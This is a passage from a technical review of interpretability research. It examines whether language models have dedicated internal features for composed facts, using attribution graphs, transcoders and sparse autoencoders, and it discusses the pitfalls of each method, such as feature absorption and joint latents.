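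In the example, Texas supplies 2.0/3.6, or 56%, of the input to the Austin latent, and Dallas supplies 11% directly. If Dallas also supplies 90% of the input to Texas, its influence through Texas is 0.56 × 0.9, or about 50%, compared with 11% along the direct path. The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

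The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then group latents with similar roles by hand. They need groups because a transcoder often has several latents for what a person would consider one concept. For example, Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active for all of them. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate of about two hours for an experienced person to analyse one prompt. Tools such as *circuit-tracer* now compute graphs for any model with pre-trained transcoders, but people still have to interpret the graphs.

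A box labelled "Texas" in a published diagram is a set of latents that someone judged to belong together, so a single box for a concept is not evidence that the model has a single feature for it.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method in March 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt. In their graph, a group of latents for Dallas activates a group for Texas. A group for "capital" activates another group, labeled "say a capital", that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital groups together then activate "say Austin", which promotes the answer.

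Beside this step-by-step route, the model also uses the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which Dallas promotes Austin directly.

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual values:

- Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named the capitals of other states.
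- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The model evidently handles the place and the type of answer separately, since the researchers could disrupt one without the other. But suppressing Dallas doesn't distinguish the two routes, because both begin there, so the researchers had to change the bridge entity instead.

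Lindsey and colleagues first analysed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group of latents for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger activation. They suggest that these places fit less naturally into a computation that normally operates on states.

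The prompt still contained "Dallas" during the swap, so a shortcut from Dallas could still have promoted "Austin". The path through the state was strong enough to override any such shortcut. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, so the result doesn't show how much each route normally contributes.

### What the shortcut could be

The shortcut, a direct link between Dallas and "say Austin", is the part of the Dallas study that most resembles a stored inference, but it need not involve a dedicated feature. In an attribution graph, features correspond to nodes, and the shortcut is an edge. The Dallas latents can serve any question about the city, and the "say Austin" latents can promote that word in any context. The association between them would then be stored in the weights rather than in a feature.

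A direct edge also doesn't have to represent the composed fact. Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state and often appear in the same texts, so Dallas might promote "Austin" whatever the question. Researchers could test this by asking the model for the governor of the state containing Dallas. An association between the cities would still raise the score of "Austin", while a stored answer to the original question should not.

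The transcoder may also exaggerate the shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines an artificial model whose computation is fully known, and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of several hops as a sum of single hops, which keeps the predictions correct but removes the intermediate steps. Common sparsity penalties encourage this. For example, a latent that responds to Dallas and "capital" together could write the output for Texas into an early layer and the output for Austin into a later one. One active latent would then replace two, which reduces the penalty. That latent would look exactly like a dedicated feature for the composed fact, even if the model had no such feature.

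Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar when a real model completed an analogy that paired Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing country. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph showed latents for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, after which the two kinds of latent reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, and the graph no longer showed the interaction between city and country. The average path from prompt to answer shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

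A transcoder with this bias toward removing steps could produce a false direct path from Dallas to Austin, but it is less likely to produce a false path through Texas. The swap with California also supports the path through Texas. The evidence for the direct path is weaker without a comparable intervention on it.

The method fixes the attention patterns, which hides other parts of the computation. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there. The graph's predictions also become less reliable across more layers. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected replacement and the real model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual answers.

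"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The Dallas prompt was one of these successes, which the paper describes as proof that a mechanism exists in a certain context. A single prompt about a famous city cannot show how often models use both the direct and the two-step route, or whether the direct route is stronger for familiar questions.

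### Lookup latents for addition

The closest thing to a dedicated feature in this work comes from arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which did not match the graph.

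The path for the last digit contains a latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, in either order. Other latents cover other pairs of digits, like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see when each latent is active. A latent that responded only to pairs ending in 6 and 9 would be active for 200 of them.

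Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a latent reads the two numbers separately. Its input is then

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u and v are the contributions of the first and second number and c is an offset. Whatever these are,

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A latent for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the latent will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can solve this by first recognising particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same result.

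This is a reason, unrelated to frequency, for the model to represent a combination separately. The problem arises when different pairs with no member in common lead to the same result. It does not arise if "say Austin" should activate only for Texas together with "capital", because a single latent can add those two inputs and apply a threshold.

The lookup latent for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a period would end. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. The latent was also active in a table of regularly rising costs and in academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year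 of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the latents for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

So the latent represents a reusable step, not the answer to a familiar question. This was hard to see from the texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed, and corrected the label only when they examined all the sums. Researchers could easily mislabel a latent for "Dallas to Austin" in the same way, and they would have no short list of cases to check it against.

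The lookup latents show that a model can represent a particular small inference with a single latent, but they only partly support the hypothesis. Each adds two digits in one operation, without a bridge entity. One-digit sums are probably common in training text, but neither paper measured their frequency. The whole table also has only 100 entries, so a model could store the rare ones too.

When a problem does have two steps, the model seems to keep them separate. For (4 + 5) × 3, Claude correctly gives 27. The latents that look up 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, but when the context indicates that a multiplication follows, they also activate latents that use 9 as an intermediate result. The model reaches the final answer through this lookup. The graph showed no sign of a lookup for the whole expression, which is probably much rarer in text than 4 + 5.

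### Parts that recombine

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, a task similar to the antonym tasks in which researchers found intermediate words with the logit lens. The graphs contained separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language. When the group for opposites was replaced with one for synonyms, the model produced a synonym in the right language, although both groups came from English prompts. This replacement needed six times the usual activation. Replacing "small" with "hot" gave the opposite of "hot", and replacing the language group changed the language of the answer. At least one link in these graphs, from the opposite group to "large", works by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the method cannot trace such changes.

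In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary SAEs to look for such parts. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs with 16,384 latents in each layer. In their example prompts, they asked for the capital, currency or language of ten countries.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the latents that were among the five most active in their layer at any token. They then linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After removing latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they were left with several separate networks, which they call components. When they deleted each component in turn, usually only two or three had a large effect on the answer. From these, they selected by hand one component for each country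 and one for each relation.

The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% when asked for the capital of China. Without the China component, it still favoured capitals, but those of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the capital component, its most likely continuations still included "China" and "Beijing", but none had a probability above 12%.

The researchers then deleted the components for what the prompt asked and amplified others. They counted a trial as successful if the model gave the answer that matched the amplified components. For example, when they asked for China's currency but amplified the components for Nigeria and "capital", the model answered "Abuja" with a probability of 70%. The procedure worked less well on two other tasks, translating English words into three languages and changing the form of verbs, for example to the past tense.

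| Task | Change the entity or word | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, a model can evidently build an answer from a country component and a relation component that came from different prompts. These components were also fairly specific to the country task. When the researchers deleted them, the model still answered 93% of the translation questions and all the verb questions correctly. The verb components were much less specific to their task, and the researchers suspect that attention handles relations such as "antonym" instead.

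Deng and colleagues compared each component with its single most influential latent. Using only these latents on country facts, they changed the country in 83% of trials, the relation in 83% and both in 75%. They conclude that concepts are distributed over populations of features. But the single latents accounted for most of the effect, and the components may contain fewer distinct features than latents. Each layer has its own SAE, and the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so a single China feature could appear as a different latent in every layer. The method would link these latents because it connects latents in neighbouring layers that are active together.

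The study was not designed to find a feature dedicated to one pair, such as China and its capital. The researchers defined the China component as only the latents shared by the components from the different China prompts, which would exclude any latent that responds to a single relation. They report that the main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, so neither contained such a latent. One could still have belonged to another component, or been too weak to rank among the top five.

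Most country components began in the first layer, while the relation components were concentrated in the last quarter to half of the model. This fits the idea that the model identifies the entity early and applies the relation later. Researchers could test whether the components also chain over two hops by amplifying "the state containing" and "capital of" together.

### Frequent words and rare ones

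Two studies from the summer of 2026 took frequency into account, though for single tokens and not for inferences.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million SAE latents from six models for those that respond to one word and its variants. Such latents are rare. Under strict criteria, GPT-2 Small had 364 among about 295,000, and 91% of those 364 were in the first layer, where the model has processed little beyond the current word.

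Words of medium frequency, rather than the most common words, were overrepresented among the single-word latents. Tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency accounted for 66.5% of these latents, against a baseline of 26.7%. Over half of the latents represented ordinary nouns, and fewer than 5% represented function words such as "the". But when Cho and colleagues deleted latents for function words, 38% of the deletions noticeably changed the word's score, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns. The number of latents for a class of words is therefore a poor guide to how much each latent matters.

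Part of the pattern may come from the SAEs. The share of single-word latents differed greatly between families of SAEs, and deleting a latent had different effects depending on the SAE's training, even for the same model and words. Cho and colleagues leave features for combinations to future work. Their result is a reason not to assume that the most common inferences are the ones with their own latents, but it doesn't show that inferences follow the same pattern as words.

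Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (June 2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether a model processes frequent and rare tokens differently. In their main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary of the Pythia models into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control group of tokens sampled by frequency. In each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran an automatic search three times per group for a small circuit of attention heads and MLPs that could do the task, which gave 75 circuits.

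The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in the circuit for one band also helped with tokens from the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so the apparent specialisation seems to come from the search method, which can return any of many equivalent sets of connections.

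To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, deleting components confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

This control tests the hypothesis more directly than the main experiment, because it compares using information in the prompt with recalling a stored answer. Copying a token requires no stored fact about it, so there is little reason for a model to treat frequent tokens separately. The researchers also compared whole attention heads and MLPs, not the features inside them, so their tests would not detect an MLP that used a dedicated feature for a frequent inference and shared features for a rare one.

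Literature searches found no study that does the same for composed facts and their features. For compositions with equally familiar hops, researchers could use attribution graphs to measure how much influence reaches the answer through the bridge entity and how much bypasses it, as in the invented example above. If frequent inferences get their own pathway, the share that bypasses the bridge entity should be larger for more frequent composed facts. Researchers would then need interventions to test whether this pathway exists in the model and not only in the transcoder, and whether it runs through a dedicated feature or a stronger connection between shared features.

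## How reliable sparse autoencoder latents are as detectors of composition

A latent that is active for the composed question about Dallas but for neither hop alone could be a product of SAE training rather than the dedicated feature that the hypothesis predicts. SAEs, like the cross-layer transcoders described earlier, are trained to describe activations using few active latents. One latent for a frequent combination can be the sparsest description even if the model represents the parts separately.

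### The price of a pair

Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length one, say for Texas and for a request for a capital. If the model activates both with strength 1, the activation vector is x = d₁ + d₂. An SAE can reconstruct x perfectly in two ways:

| Code | Reconstruction | L1 penalty | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate latents | 1 · d₁ + 1 · d₂ | 2 | 2 |
| One joint latent | √2 · (d₁ + d₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 |

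The sum d₁ + d₂ has length √2, while the SAE's own directions must have length one, so the joint latent needs a strength of √2. Without this length constraint, training could shrink the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Both codes reconstruct the sum exactly, so the joint latent lowers the loss by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, each time the pair occurs, where λ is the weight of the penalty. For n features, each with strength one, the penalty is nλ with separate latents and √n·λ with a joint latent, so the reduction grows with n.

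Other sparsity rules also favour the joint latent. When it replaces two separate latents, a penalty that counts active latents falls from 2 to 1, and an SAE limited to a fixed number of active latents can use the freed one to represent something else.

However, a joint latent takes up a place in the dictionary that the SAE could use for a single feature with no latent yet. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 adds a squared error of 1 whenever the feature occurs. With λ at 0.1, giving that feature a latent reduces the loss by about 0.90 per occurrence, while a joint latent for a pair reduces it by about 0.056. (Both figures allow for the slight shrinking of strengths that the penalty causes.) A pair must therefore occur about 16 times as often as the missing feature for its latent to reduce the loss by the same amount. By this arithmetic, a growing dictionary would first cover the common single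 features, then add common pairs alongside rare single features.

That makes the confound serious. A researcher who compared latents with the training text could find that frequent compositions have their own latents and rare ones don't, as the hypothesis predicts, even if the model had no feature for any composition.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tests the effect on data with two sets of two features, analogous to two colours and two shapes. Every input had one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and SAEs were trained on the result. In a group of five SAEs with the same settings, all five learned combinations, and only one learned any of the true features. Changing the learning rate and penalty weights did not solve the problem. An extra penalty on similar directions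 also failed, because the four combinations are as far apart as the four true features.

If colours never occur without shapes, "red circle" arguably describes the data as accurately as "red" and "circle" do. The experimenters therefore let 75% of the inputs contain only one feature, so that each feature appeared alone in 18.75% of inputs and each pair appeared in 6.25%. More of the SAEs then found the true features, but no setting made them do so reliably.

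This toy case is unusually favourable to joint latents because it has as many pairs as features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 10,000 pairs but only 200 features, and each pair would be 100 times rarer than its parts. The experimenters expect SAEs to recover the true features in such data. The SAEs trained on the small binding model described earlier fit this expectation, since they had no clean latents for its 1,000 entity-relation pairs. But the experimenters leave open what happens when one pair is far more common than the others, which is the case the hypothesis is about.

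Latents from real language models can also be split into parts. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) cites an experiment that trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". It approximated the first SAE's 49,152 latent directions with a dictionary of only 2,304 entries, using about four for each direction.

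The Einstein latent splits into properties rather than hops, but a latent for "Dallas to Austin" could be split the same way. If its direction were roughly the sum of the directions for Texas and "capital", it would probably be a joint latent. However, splitting a direction does not prove that the model uses the parts. Latents with related meanings tend to have similar directions, and a small dictionary can approximate a larger one by dropping rare details. If the parts left much of the direction unexplained, that would be more interesting, although it could also be an SAE error.

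### A bridge entity that drops out of the trace

The same pressure towards sparsity can hide an intermediate step. Suppose a model always represents Texas when it represents Dallas. An SAE can then add the Texas direction to its Dallas latent and leave the Texas latent inactive whenever Dallas appears. The reconstruction is still correct, but it uses one active latent instead of two. A researcher who looks for Texas in the trace will find nothing and may conclude that the model went directly from Dallas to the answer.

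Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It occurs when features form a hierarchy, in which one feature (the child) is active only when another (the parent) is. They demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The first was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

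To find absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and reached an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe found, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

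Deleting the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's choice of letter than deleting any other latent. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the deletion, it had no significant effect. The model therefore needed the component absorbed from the other latent to spell the word.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Latents in very sparse SAEs tended to be seldom wrong but missed many cases, while those in less sparse SAEs caught more cases but were wrong more often. None matched the linear probe. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. It also stops working after layer 17, because attention has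 by then moved the information about the letter to another position.

Splitting is a related effect in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent. One of the Gemma SAEs had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a small l. This is harmless if the researcher notices it. In a search for composition, though, a Texas latent might split into one for Texas in questions about capitals and another for Texas in sports reports. A researcher could mistake the first for a feature dedicated to composition, even though only the dictionary size had changed.

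Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when general latents are cheaper than specific ones. They give each member of a family, such as the cities of Texas, a direction v + αrᵢ. The vector v is common to the family, rᵢ belongs to one member, and α sets how much the members differ. If k members are active at once, the costs are

specific latents: λk

one family latent: λ + α²k

Here λ is the penalty for each active latent, and α²k is the error from ignoring the differences between members. The family latent gives a lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). If α² is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 for two active members and 0.125 for five. With a single active member, the specific latent always gives the lower loss, because it has the same penalty as the family latent and leaves no error. A question about Dallas names only one city, so an SAE with enough latents has another reason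 to represent it with a specific latent, regardless of what the model computes.

The formula compares two pure strategies and does not cover mixtures of them. In what is called absorption here, the family latent replaces the specific ones, which is the reverse of the spelling example. On artificial data, the formula predicted the point of change to within 15% in all 30 settings, and SAEs trained on such data approximately matched the prediction in 12 of 16 cases.

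The evidence from a real model is less direct. Zhang and colleagues compared how well the SAE directions of Pythia 160M matched word families and their individual members. On families not used to develop the measure, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. They had originally registered a different measure, but it depended mostly on family size. Adding a family direction to the activations changed the model's answers no more than adding a member's direction did, so the result does not identify a single latent for the family.

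### Latents for reasoning that respond to words

A latent can also respond to the wording that usually accompanies an inference. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined this for written reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier studies had often labelled latents "reasoning features" if they were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Worked solutions also contain phrases such as "let's break down" and "wait", so a latent for those phrases would get the same label.

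For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text. They then took the few words or short phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. This alone made between 45% and 90% of the latents more active, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the latents.

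Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted words. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each latent detected and write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the latent at more than half its usual maximum. The other was a paraphrase of a worked solution that kept the argument but should activate the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini found counterexamples for every latent and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature.

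The standard is strict enough that a latent would fail if it represented only one kind of reasoning in one style of writing, or if it mixed a phrase with some of the reasoning. The same language model also wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The researchers leave open the possibility that models represent reasoning internally, since the representation could be spread over many features.

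They also explain why an SAE might mostly record the phrase. Suppose that an activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the direction for "wait", and a varied part of typical length 1 spread over 100 directions, so that each of its components is about 0.1. If the directions are perpendicular, minimising the squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight λ reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ at 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Only about 5% of the varied components exceed the cut-off of 0.2, and the code retains roughly 1% of that part's squared length. The SAE therefore mostly records the cue, even though both parts were equally strong in the activation.

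These experiments used text with written-out reasoning, but the same test would work for inferences that a model makes internally. A latent for the composed fact should be active on "Which city is the seat of government for the part of the US where Dallas lies?", which requires the inference but uses few of the important words from the Dallas question. It should be inactive on "The capital project in Dallas won state funding", which contains most of those words but requires no inference.

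### What happens when compositions are rare

Suppose a latent does well on such tests and is active on 90% of passages that contain a composed inference and only 5% of passages that don't. If 1% of passages contain one, then 10,000 passages include 100 with a composed inference and 9,900 without. The latent is active on 90 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900, so about 15% of the passages that activate it (90 of 585) contain a composed inference.

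The same latent would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of passage:

| Share of passages with the composition | Correct activations per 10,000 | False activations per 10,000 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |

Researchers often use balanced sets to find candidate latents. Ma and colleagues, for example, sampled 1,000 texts from each of their collections. This is a sensible way to begin, but accuracy on a balanced set does not carry over to ordinary text. If 1% of passages are composed, the latent in the table would have to be active on less than 0.9% of the others for even half the passages it flags to be composed.

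The last two rows, which matter most for the hypothesis, describe latents that distinguish a composed inference from other text equally well, but a far larger share of activations are correct for the latent that detects the common composition. A researcher who ranked latents by this share would conclude that frequent compositions have cleaner features, even though the difference comes entirely from how often each composition occurs. To compare common and rare compositions, researchers should report separately how often a latent is active when the composition is present and when it is absent.

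### New combinations of familiar parts

A detector may have learned which features usually occur together. If "the state containing" appeared in an SAE's training text only alongside "capital of", a latent for the first relation could respond to the second. It would then miss the first relation in "the governor of the state containing Dallas".

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations with known features. In the simplest version, the training data paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test paired features 1 and 3. Linear probes that did well on familiar pairs could fail badly on the new one, and SAEs did no better.

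Detection is difficult partly because superposition causes interference, which can stop a linear readout from recovering a feature. For a million features of which 100 are active at once, the researchers estimate that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a non-linear method needs about 920. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough for the non-linear method but not for the linear readout.

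An SAE's non-linear encoder computes all the latent strengths in one pass. Older sparse coding methods work on each activation separately, starting with every strength at zero and adjusting the strengths step by step until the sum of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty stops falling. The one-pass encoder might seem the likely source of errors, since it has learned shortcuts from familiar combinations.

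To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the step-by-step method, which hardly improved recovery of the features. When they gave the same method the true dictionary, accuracy on new combinations was about 97%. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, whose directions are substantially wrong. A dictionary full of joint latents would have this fault, because a latent for features 1 and 2 is of little use for an input that contains features 1 and 3.

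Using the step-by-step method to also learn the dictionary worked better on small problems. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. In an experiment with 100 features, it recovered them almost perfectly from about 1,000 examples, while more data did not close the gap for SAEs. But with 10,000 features, which is probably far fewer than language models have, the correlation between the recovered and true features fell to about 0.3.

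### Latents that change with the context

Researchers often look for a composition by comparing two prompts and finding the latents that are active in only one of them. This assumes that the other active latents stay the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this assumption by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "This is a yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

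One experiment compared the latents active at the noun in 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the original latents were no longer active once adjectives were added. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and often in later layers. Models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern. On artificial data made from known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original latents, so the method does not always fail.

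Absorption could explain some of the losses, because a latent for yellow objects might replace a more general one, although SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable earlier in the computation. Of these, around 80% had an input close to zero at the noun, so their directions had weakened without strongly reversing.

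The model itself may also represent a shovel differently once the text describes it. In that case, some of the changes are real and there is no fixed set of shovel features. Bolik and colleagues cannot fully distinguish this from faults in the SAEs.

A difference in which latents are active on two prompts is weak evidence that the model has a feature for composition. If 50 latents are active at a word, adding an irrelevant adjective might switch off 10 to 30 of them. "The capital of Texas" and "the capital of the state containing Dallas" differ by much more than an adjective, so many latents will probably change whether or not the model has such a feature. A useful comparison also needs prompts that change the wording by a similar amount but keep the number of hops the same.

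### Effects that do not add up

Deleting latents one at a time can also give a false picture of their combined effect. Without the small direct contribution from Dallas, the invented "Austin" latent from the attribution graphs has a value of 3.2 when both Texas and the capitals group are present, and zero otherwise, because neither reaches the threshold alone. Deleting either one lowers the value by 3.2. These two effects add up to 6.4, but deleting both lowers the value by only 3.2.

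Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed them in 384 different combinations and recorded the effect on the model's behaviour. They fitted one formula with a separate effect for each latent and another with extra terms for pairs:

g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

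S is the set of latents that remain, and g(S) is the resulting behaviour, such as the score of the correct answer. The first sum runs over the latents in S and the second over pairs of latents in S. The researchers fitted the formulas on 256 combinations and tested them on the other 128. Their main measure is the share of the variation in g that the formula without pairs does not explain.

This share was above zero in all 57 settings of model, layer and task, though it was often small. In the three main models, it was higher for factual recall than for copying or for matching a verb to its subject. Adding pairs improved the predicted ranking of the combinations in all 18 main comparisons, but the average correlation with the true ranking rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with 16 published directions on a set of exam questions,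 where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779.

Features can interact strongly even when the unexplained share is small. In the Austin example, the four combinations of inputs give the values 0, 0, 0 and 3.2. A formula with separate effects for Texas and "capital" explains two-thirds of this variation, although neither input has any effect without the other. When 14 more latents have simple, separate effects, the share due to this interaction is even smaller.

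A strong pair term for Texas and "capital" would suggest that a later layer combines them, as the step-by-step route requires, but it would not show that the model has a single feature for the combination. If the SAE had a latent for such a feature, deleting that latent alone could account for the whole effect, and no pair term would be needed.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the measurement with random directions that covered the same part of the activation space. The SAE directions left less variation unexplained in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the SAE directions typically left 2% of the variation unexplained, and the random directions left 12%. So the SAE directions are better units for describing the model's behaviour than arbitrary ones, even if they are not the model's own features. But how well an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide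 to how well the effects of its latents added up.

### Proposed repairs

Step-by-step sparse coding has worked on real activations at moderate scale. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared it with SAEs on eight text classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 16,384 entries. Average accuracy was 95.8% with step-by-step coding, 94.6% with an SAE and 95.6% with a probe on the raw activations. Step-by-step coding beat the probe by only 0.2 percentage points, and the tasks did not involve unseen combinations of concepts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text, so it is unclear whether the larger gains on artificial data would carry over to natural text.

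Another approach is to specify in advance which concepts some of the latents should represent. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserve one latent, or slot, for each relation in a fixed list and leave thousands of others free. They first train the SAE in the usual way, then add three terms to the loss in a second stage. One rewards the correct slot for being the most active, another penalizes the free latents for carrying the same information, and the third trains a small additional network to predict the answer from the slots.

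They applied this to GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on artificial facts. In one-hop questions with six possible relations, switching from one slot to another changed the answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. In two-hop questions with 20 relations, switching succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE.

AlignSAE helps researchers identify and control relations they already know about, but it cannot discover whether the model has a dedicated feature for a relation. Yang and colleagues note that the match between slots and relations comes from the supervised training and need not reflect the model's own structure. Given labels for "mother of the mother of", the method could probably produce a grandmother slot by adding the directions for two separate relations, as a trained probe can. The two-hop result is also relevant to silent composition only if the model does not write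 down the intermediate answer. If it does, each swap only has to control one hop at a time.

A more theoretical response is to define what makes a feature atomic, so that combinations no longer count. One candidate comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Let W be a matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions and h a list of strengths. The condition is that

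(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for some δ below 1 and every h with at most 2k non-zero entries. No two different codes with up to k active entries can then produce the same activation.

A dictionary that contains d₁, d₂ and their joint latent breaks this rule for k = 2. The strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) give the same activation, so their difference gives zero. A theory built on this condition would therefore rule out having both the parts and their exact sum in one dictionary, but it would not settle which of them to keep. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between a unique code for a given dictionary and a unique dictionary for given data. The second requires data that are sparse and varied enough. If the parts of a very frequent composition seldom appear separately, the data may not be varied enough.

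### Checks for a candidate latent

The failures above suggest tests that a latent should pass before researchers treat it as a dedicated feature. The example in the table is a latent for the composed fact that links Dallas to Austin.

| Check | What a dedicated feature should do | What the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-matched controls | Appear more often for frequent compositions than for rare ones with equally common hops | Latents that exist because a city or relation is common |
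| Unseen combinations | Respond to new wordings of the question, but not to the same words in a text without the inference | Latents for particular words or for features that usually occur together |
| Swap of the bridge entity | On the direct route, stay active and continue to promote "Austin" when California replaces Texas | Joint latents for Texas and "capital" |
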